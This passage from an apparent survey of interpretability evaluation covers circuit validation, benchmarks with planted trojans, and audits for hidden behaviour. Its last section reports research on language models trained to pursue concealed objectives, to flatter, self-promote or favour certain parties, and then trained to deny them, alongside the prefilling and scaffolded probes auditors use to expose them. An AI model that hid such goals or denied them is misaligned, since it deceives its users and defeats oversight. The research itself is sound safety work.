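One hypothesis might be that the classifier's diagnosis depends only on a unit that represents whether there is a drain. For an X-ray with heart-monitor wires but no drain, the researcher can replace the unit's value with its value on any other X-ray without a drain. If the unit actually responds to all thin bright lines, this usually removes the activity caused by the wires, so the predicted probability falls and the hypothesis fails. But if no X-ray in the dataset has wires without a drain, the false hypothesis may pass. An empty hypothesis that every component represents the entire input also passes,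 because only the same X-ray counts as equivalent and so the test leaves every value unchanged.

Separating the paths takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with two blocks each, and a path can go through or around each of the 24 blocks. That makes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths before counting attention heads separately. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their study because they are often impractical.

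Causal scrubbing mostly makes replacements that should leave the output alone. Interchange interventions make replacements that should change it in a predictable way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A candidate algorithm first computes "is the first pair equal?" and then compares that with the second pair. The test goes like this, with words in place of the paper's lists of numbers:

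1. Choose a part of the network's activation that supposedly holds the answer to "is the first pair equal?"
2. Take a base input, such as (cat, cat, dog, fox). Its first pair is equal and its second is not, so the answer is "no".
3. Take a source input whose first pair is unequal, such as (owl, bee, dog, dog).
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but use the source's value for the first pair. Now both pairs count as unequal, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".
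5. Run the network on the base input, patch in the chosen part from its run on the source, and see whether its answer also becomes "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions in which the network and the algorithm agree. The patches between Paris and Tokyo in RAVEL are a simple example of these interventions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding the part of the network to patch.

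### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score of 87% does not show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the scores with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, how well the rest of the model does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
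- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless one matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, so their structure was known. The other four each perform one task: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), picking the right name, completing a date range with a later year, or filling in a Python function's documentation.

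| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |

The compiled circuits are a useful check that a correct circuit can pass the tests, but the other circuits' failures are harder to interpret. The equivalence test measures how often a circuit does better than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every example therefore fails, while one that is far worse on half the examples and slightly better on the rest passes. Each test also takes as its null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so even a poor circuit may pass with few examples, and a nearly perfect one may fail with many.

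Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, and concluded that even those that failed the strict tests are far from random parts of the model. Two of the circuits could be smaller, since removing 20% of their connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The independence failures are more serious, because they mean that something outside the circuit still carries information about the task, as would happen if the circuit left out a backup component.

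### Circuits with provable guarantees

All of these tests use a finite set of inputs, and a circuit could stop matching the network on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this cannot happen within a certain region. For a given image x, they guarantee that

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within a distance ε of x

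Researchers have used verification software to prove a bound on the difference between a circuit's output and the full network's. They joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. To find the circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the software could still prove the bound. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the difference only on sample images.

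| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that kept the bound throughout | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it found violated the bound for some input close to the images used to find them. The circuits proved to satisfy the bound were only slightly larger. A related guarantee addresses part of Miller's criticism because it covers every value that the ablated parts can take while the network processes images from the region. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or average ablation satisfied this guarantee.

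The method currently works only on small networks. Hadad and colleagues used image classifiers that are standard in competitions for verification software, and their circuits had between about 5 and 66 components, each a single neuron or an image filter. The slowest proofs averaged 90 minutes per circuit. They acknowledge that verification cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

They also show that "minimal" has several meanings. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The network combines the components with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

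v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

Equal terms cancel, so the output is simply x₂. Each of these circuits gives the right output for every input:

| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₆ | Removing at least one of the components (here v₁) breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any component or group breaks it |
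| v₁ | No working circuit is smaller |

A search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time can drop only v₆. Removing any one of the remaining five then changes the output, so the search stops there and never finds v₁ alone. The resulting five-component circuit is minimal only in the second sense. With suitable guarantees on both the inputs and the ablated values, adding components to a working circuit cannot break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search then ends with a circuit from which nothing can be removed, as in the third row.

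More than one such circuit can exist. In this example, v₁ alone meets the standard, and so do the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs compute x₂ by cancelling x₁, while v₁ copies x₂ directly. The guarantee concerns the match between two outputs, which is perfect for all five circuits.

### The argument that explanations are not identifiable

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that this problem is general. Their argument runs as follows:

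1. An explanation of a behaviour names an algorithm and says where in the network it runs.
2. Researchers accept an explanation if a circuit reproduces the network's output and its parts fit the algorithm, or if the network follows the algorithm under interchange interventions.
3. For one network and one behaviour, many explanations pass these tests perfectly.
4. Most of them are incompatible, because they name different intermediate steps or put the same steps in different places.
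5. Passing the tests therefore does not show that an explanation is the right one.

The evidence for the third premise comes from networks so small that the researchers could list every circuit. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

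Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched, in 159 ways altogether.

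As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation from the search that began with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

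These figures probably exaggerate the problem for realistic tasks. Two inputs of 0 or 1 allow only four cases (apart from some added noise), which is very little evidence for choosing between algorithms. The circuit test also checked only whether a circuit was sufficient, so two redundant circuits would both count as perfect. But ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, and adding all the earlier layers to any of them gives a working circuit for the whole network.

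Sutter and colleagues attack interchange interventions from another side. Before patching, a researcher can translate the activation into a different set of numbers, patch some of those, and translate back. DAS only allows translations that rotate the activation, on the assumption that concepts lie along directions. The theory behind interchange interventions has no such limit. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, if four more conditions hold:

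- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

The proof depends on something like a lookup table. If every input produces a unique activation, an unrestricted translation can identify the inputs involved and then supply an activation that later layers turn into the algorithm's answer. The translation carries out the algorithm, and the network only passes on the result.

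Experiments went further than the theorem by finding a match even in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the translation and tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. It matched randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million weights, with 100% accuracy. In the four-item task, the match with a random network was over 80% accurate.

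The match had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that the translation had not been trained on. The translation had apparently memorised names instead of finding a general rule.

### Replies to the argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of ambiguity. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, as when many probes fit the same data. The paper proposes restricting which explanations count, for instance by limiting their complexity. Overdetermination means the network itself contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Here the paper proposes asking richer causal questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

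The paper associates underspecification mainly with predictive methods, such as probes, and overdetermination with causal ones. Sutter's result does not fit that division well. It involves interchange interventions, which are a causal method, but a random network that cannot do the task is unlikely to contain several mechanisms for doing it. The flexibility was in how the network was translated into the algorithm, so this looks more like underspecification.

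The distinction matters because the wrong remedy can hide a working component. If either of two drain detectors is enough, a rule that prefers the smallest circuit will pick one arbitrarily and leave out the other. Ablating both would reveal that each is sufficient.

Allowing only linear translations helps with Sutter's problem. In the 410-million-weight model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most powerful translation was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear version for this case but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Some concepts do not seem to lie along directions, and a linear method would miss those. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Requiring translations to work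 on new names is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how networks store information.

Preferring simple explanations is less convincing as a general rule. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

Researchers can also ask richer causal questions by requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, as the completeness test does, or to predict the effect of ablating combinations of parts. This would eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits if redundancy explains their success. However, the number of combinations grows very quickly, and some rival explanations may pass every feasible test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world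 differently but predict the same experimental results.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, question whether all rival explanations differ. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate whether two networks share an explanation without specifying what it is. For each network, they make variants by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, then score the pair of networks by comparing the variants' activations. The score is 1 if activations are no more similar between variants of the same network than between variants of different networks, and 0 if they are always more similar between variants of the same network.

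One test used transformers with six hand-written methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted. Pairs of networks with the same method got high scores. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting method and one counting method averaged 0.01. Another test used the Mary and John task, for which earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

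This is promising for deciding whether an explanation of a small model also applies to a large one. It helps less in choosing between two explanations of a single network. The language-model variants came from altering everything outside a circuit that other researchers had already identified, so a mistake in that circuit would carry over. Merging equivalent explanations would probably shrink Méloux's 45,543 considerably, since many may put the same logic gates in different neurons, but explanations that use different gates would remain separate. Equivalence also comes in degrees, as the 0.43 between sorting methods shows, so someone has to decide how much similarity is enough.

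The last reply is to accept the ambiguity and use whichever explanation best lets people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, and Méloux and colleagues consider it a legitimate option. They note that Wu and colleagues had defended DAS partly on these grounds, because the directions it finds do let people predict and change a model's output.

How well an explanation can be tested by its predictions depends on which predictions count. "Component A detects chest drains" and "components A and B each detect chest drains" predict the same diagnosis for every X-ray, so someone who only wants to forecast diagnoses does not need to know which is true. An engineer who wants to stop the classifier from relying on drains does need to know, because if B also detects them, ablating A alone would not remove that reliance.

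## Benchmarks built on models with known answers

To make it easier to choose between rival explanations, researchers build networks for which the right explanation is known. They compile a program into weights, train a network to follow a given algorithm, or plant a flaw in an otherwise normal model.

| Source of the answer | What is certain | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Every weight, and the program behind it | A method that works here will work on trained networks |
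| Network trained to follow an algorithm | The network matches the algorithm under the interventions tested | It would also match under other interventions |
| Planted flaw | A trigger changes the output, and how often | How the network produces the change, and that it has no similar flaws of its own |

### Compiled programs

Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a network that computes the share of x's in a text. That network came from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler built to produce models with known answers. It translates programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on one position at a time, such as checking whether a character is an x, become MLP layers, and operations that collect information from other positions become attention heads. Every variable gets its own directions, at right angles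 to those of every other variable. In Miller's network, each activation has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the character is an x, and one holds the share so far.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training them to compress their activations into fewer dimensions. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It had apparently stopped using a separate slot for each possible position in the sorted list and begun to store the position as a single number. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked. Training makes a network more realistic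 partly by letting it depart from the program, which also makes the correct explanation less certain.

### Networks trained to follow an algorithm

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) restricts how far the network can depart from the algorithm. It assigns each step of the algorithm to a component, applies the same interchange interventions to the algorithm and the network during training, and penalises any difference in their outputs. An earlier version of this training left the unassigned components free, and some of them helped compute the answer. The stricter version also patches the unassigned components and penalises the network if its output changes. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

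The 16 main networks passed both kinds of intervention every time on validation data. Replacing a component outside the circuit with its average also had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes had an effect. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they consider zero ablation unreliable. A component outside the circuit can add a constant that the output depends on. Patching would miss this, just as it missed the positions in the counting network.

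Méloux and colleagues showed that many different algorithms can pass interchange interventions on the same network. This is less of a problem for Gupta and colleagues' networks, because they chose the location of each step in advance and trained everything else to be irrelevant. How each component carries out its step is still unknown. The training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and kept only the eight networks that passed a check.

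### Planted trojans

A planted flaw gives a less complete answer, about behaviour only. The tags and blurs in Adebayo's X-ray experiments were of this kind, and AuditBench uses hidden behaviours in language models in the same way. An early benchmark for image classifiers comes from Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

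| Type of trojan | Example | How often the four trojans of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | A smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A jaguar-skin look makes the answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

They planted each patch and style trojan by altering and relabelling one training image in 3,000. For the natural-object trojans, they changed only the labels. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

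The first experiment tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did. The main experiment tested nine tools that don't need such images, because they generate pictures or find patches that push the network towards a chosen class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 people did the same with the pictures from all nine tools.

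With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time, about six of the 12 trojans. Guessing would get one and a half right on average. The most successful tools searched for recognisable patches that fool the network, or generated a picture that maximises the score for the target class. A tool designed to find trojans a few pixels in size was among the worst. Pictures of what activates internal neurons helped less than pictures of what activates the output, which is discouraging for attempts to find flaws by inspecting single neurons. No tool worked for the style trojans.

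A follow-up competition set a new record a year later. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) also reports results for four secret trojans, which meet the requirement that investigators not know the answer. All five teams found the spoon trigger, which made the network label photographs as lawn mowers, and two teams found all four triggers. But both of those teams compared the network with one that had no trojans, which makes the search much easier. An auditor of the X-ray classifier would not have a version known to be sound for comparison.

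### Scoring circuits without an answer key

Other benchmarks use ordinary models and replace the answer key with a causal or practical test. *MIB* does this for circuits and single variables, in four language models with 117 million to 8 billion weights. Its tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It also uses RAVEL's questions about cities, but only for variables.

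A circuit method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked share k of them, patches the rest, and measures the model's preference m for the right answer:

f(k) = (m with the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Two scores summarise f over all circuit sizes:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best

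If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which counts as better than a perfect copy of the model, whose CPR would be 1. CMD would be 0.5, which counts as worse than the copy's 0. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining what the model does.

The best method overall in 2025 was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, against 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. The easier tasks left little room for improvement. In an open competition later that year, each of the three teams had a method that scored 0.02 for GPT-2 on the names task, where the best gradient-based methods had scored 0.03. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, found no clear winner, because one team did best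 on CMD and another on CPR.

Progress since then has been uneven. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks for the largest model and the second best on the other two. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) only roughly matched existing gradient-based methods. By October, the choice of score could still reverse a ranking. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, which penalises this, averaging about 0.24 against about 0.92 for MAttr.

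For single variables, *MIB* measures how often an interchange intervention changes the model's answer in the way an algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search scored highest in 2025, and SAE units scored no better than neurons. When the variable was the country a city is in, the average scores across layers in Llama 3.1 were 58% for distributed alignment search, 53% for neurons and 50% for SAE units.

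The addition task shows the difficulty of testing methods on a model whose algorithm is unknown. The proposed algorithm adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If researchers patch in the carry value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. No method achieved this more often than chance in Gemma 2, and there were only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, so a low score could mean either that the methods failed to find it or that it doesn't exist.

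### Scoring sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* evaluates SAEs on eight measures, including reconstruction, probing, written descriptions, feature absorption and RAVEL. Its developers used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation. The developers took the result as evidence that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. On several tasks, methods that use no SAE did better than every SAE tested.

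Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the SHIFT experiment with professors and nurses, in which units were judged by hand. Researchers ablate the few SAE units most associated with gender and measure how much better a probe trained on the biased data then predicts profession.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with this measure. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2, SCR with 500 ablated units fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With ten units, a standard setting, it fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. SAEs that were better at recovering the true directions got lower SCR scores when many units were ablated.

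Both tests count against SCR, and because they have different weaknesses, together they make a strong case for Chanin's advice to stop using it to compare SAEs. Neither would be conclusive alone, since longer training might really make some SAEs worse at separating concepts, for instance through feature absorption, and artificial activations may be unlike real ones. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, also fell during training. *Aligned Training*, published in the same month, relies partly on SCR. Its SCR results are now weak evidence that its new training method is an improvement. The method scored higher than the standard one at every sparsity level in one model but only at some levels in another.

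The remaining measures are better at telling very different SAEs apart than similar ones. When Chanin trained four close variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of the seven were measures of reconstruction. The most dependable of the others was a probing score based on the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, in which researchers change a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. When labelled data was used to select and label the units, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* uses as a reference. The low scores in 2025 were therefore at least partly due to how researchers chose and labelled units. But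 an SAE that needs labelled examples loses one of its main attractions, the ability to find concepts nobody has labelled.

### Does success on planted mechanisms transfer?

The main objection to planted answers is that a method might find them for reasons that do not apply to mechanisms a network learns by itself. A planted mechanism may be cleaner, as in compiled networks, where each variable has its own directions. It may also be stronger, and Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real bugs. Finally, it may be in an unusual place, because researchers can choose which component performs each step, as Gupta and colleagues did.

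One reply is that tests with planted answers set only a minimum standard. Lindner and colleagues say this about compiled networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue similarly in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE design is unlikely to work on real models if it fails on artificial data that fit its assumptions perfectly. On their data, one design improved its reconstructions without learning the true directions.

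This reply works only if the planted case is easier for the method being tested. Plain attribution patching did poorly on *InterpBench*, where Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every intervention. The same method did well on many of the ordinary models in *MIB*, with a CMD of 0.01 for Llama 3.1 on the names task. Its failure on the planted circuits may be a side effect of how researchers planted them, and someone who had required methods to succeed on those circuits first would have rejected a useful method.

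The type of trigger seems to have mattered more than a trojan's strength in whether people found it. The style trojans worked 82–100% of the time, yet every tool failed on them, while two teams found all four secret trojans, which worked only 18–40% of the time. The secret triggers were all ordinary objects that are easy to draw and name, whereas a faint blur or a scanner's texture is probably closer to the style trojans.

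Gupta and colleagues compared compiled networks, their own networks, and normally trained networks on 11 tasks. They ran one circuit-finding method on each network, ablated everything the method rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different thresholds. Their own networks resembled the normally trained ones more closely than the compiled networks did. This is good evidence that they improved on compiled networks, but it is weak evidence about large language models, because the normally trained networks were also tiny and had only one task each.

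*MIB* allows a rougher comparison because it also trained one network with a known circuit for the names task. On that network, it scored each method by the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| How the method scores connections | Known circuit (high is good) | CMD in GPT-2 (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
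| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patches each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with values from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection in turn had the best score in GPT-2 but the worst, 0.28, on the known circuit. The developers suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, but too little data should push a score towards 0.5, and a score of 0.28 means that the method tended to rank the circuit's connections below the others. The network may be unusual, or the two scores may measure different things. One planted network isn't enough to tell, but the table is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on planted circuits will hold elsewhere.

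### Tuning methods to a benchmark

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers adjust their methods to raise their scores, and the scores become weaker evidence of anything else. *MIB* has some protection against this. It keeps one test set private, and for the names task, that set contains names and objects absent from the public data. It also includes two tasks that few or no interpretability researchers had studied, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks.

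A private test set helps against memorised examples, but it can't fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. The best CPR for GPT-2 in the 2025 competition was 2.43, so the circuits' preference for the right name was on average about 2.4 times the full model's. A developer who keeps raising CPR will find circuits that describe the model less accurately because they do the task better than it does.

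Flexible methods can also do part of the task themselves. Two new versions of distributed alignment search raised the score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible version could find variables that are not in the model, and call for further controls. An obvious one would be to run the new versions on a randomised copy of Llama, since Sutter and colleagues had found near-perfect matches even in random networks.

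Noise rewards persistence too. When Chanin repeated SCR with 500 ablated units on one fixed SAE, the standard deviation of the score was 0.022. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants and reports the best. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

1.54 × 0.022 ≈ 0.034

Differences between training runs would add to this. Repeating the evaluation with several seeds and reporting every variant would remove most of the illusion.

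### The missing benchmark

No benchmark yet consists of mechanisms that large models learned naturally and whose explanations researchers accept on independent grounds. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

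Researchers have already used the circuit that picks "Mary" in GPT-2 as an answer key, but it is known to be incomplete and failed all three of Shi's statistical tests. It also came from patching experiments, so a benchmark based on it would favour methods that patch in the same way, even if they shared the original researchers' mistakes. Something similar happens in *MIB*, where circuits found by patching in values from other inputs score best partly because the benchmark ablates in that way too.

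Training data is probably the most promising alternative source of independent grounds. Comparing the X-ray classifier with one trained on images in which drains do not predict the diagnosis could confirm a naturally learned flaw without any interpretability method. The same comparison would be far more expensive for a large language model, and it would establish only what the model relies on. It would not show which components are responsible, or which of several rival circuits that produce the same output the model uses.

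## Auditing models for hidden behaviour

In an audit, an investigator searches a model for unwanted behaviour or goals that nobody has described to them. Testing for a specific flaw is narrower. Someone who already suspects that the X-ray classifier relies on chest drains can paste drains onto a few hundred images and count how many diagnoses change. An auditor starts without that suspicion and must first discover that the classifier might rely on drains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed tests for known risks from adversarial auditing.

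Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, built one AI agent to write a test for a behaviour from a description, and another to discover a hidden goal without any description. The first agent's test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The second agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. The agents worked on different models, so this is not a fair comparison of difficulty, but the gap is very large.

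Most validation tests check one explanation at a time, whereas an audit tests a whole method. For an auditor using an SAE to find a flaw, the flaw has to show up in some unit, the unit's description has to be roughly right, and the auditor has to notice it among thousands of harmless ones. If the audit fails, the result doesn't show which of these went wrong. Even a successful audit is little evidence that any single explanation is correct, because a false description can still help the auditor find the flaw. For example, if a unit that responds to thin bright lines is wrongly labelled "hospital equipment", the label might still prompt the auditor to paste tubes into images.

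### The auditing game of 2025

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed using such games to validate audits. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this. The model learned from invented documents what reward models supposedly score highly. One document described a fictional Oxford study which found that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even in dishes where it does not belong.

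The model's habit involving chocolate and its habit of recommending bottled water too often both came from a hidden objective. A team that reported only these habits would have missed that objective.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. It lacked both the weights and the training data, which described the reward models' supposed preferences in plain English. Because no team had one without the other, the results do not show which kind of access mattered more.

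People cannot play the same game twice, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The 13% success rate comes from these runs. A single agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent using this same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

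Natural language autoencoders also helped the auditor in Anthropic's later test. This test provides better evidence about internal tools because the auditor had no training data to search. But like the 2025 game, it involved a single hidden objective.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user, self-promoting, or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others need a trigger. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

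All the targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

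Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. In Sheshadri and colleagues' first release, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. For both, an automated attacker extracted confessions and an AI model rewrote them as innocent answers. The milder method trained the target to imitate the innocent answers. The stricter one, KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and cut the two rates to about 2% and 1%. With two ways of planting each of the 14 behaviours and two ways of concealing it, there are 56 models in total.

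The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses. A larger Claude model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The auditor makes 16 attempts at each target with each tool set-up.

There were 13 set-ups. In the default one, the agent could only chat with the target. Each of the others added one tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box tools read or change its internals:

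- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer, such as "my real goal is to". In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues a piece of text outside any conversation.
- Petri, an earlier auditing program, had already held hundreds of conversations with each target. The agent could read the 50 most suspicious.
- Two white-box tools steer the target, one with a direction for honesty and the other with a direction derived from prefilled confessions.
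- Three more white-box tools read activations. They are an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which shows the words that an intermediate layer already favours.
- Scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion have another AI model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run the target on all of them, and return the results.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
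|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Much of their advantage came from target models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained targets with milder concealment and 82.6% on those with stricter concealment. This makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour will tend to write more of them when it continues a text. On targets that combined conversation training with strict concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

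White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of targets:

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | About zero |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
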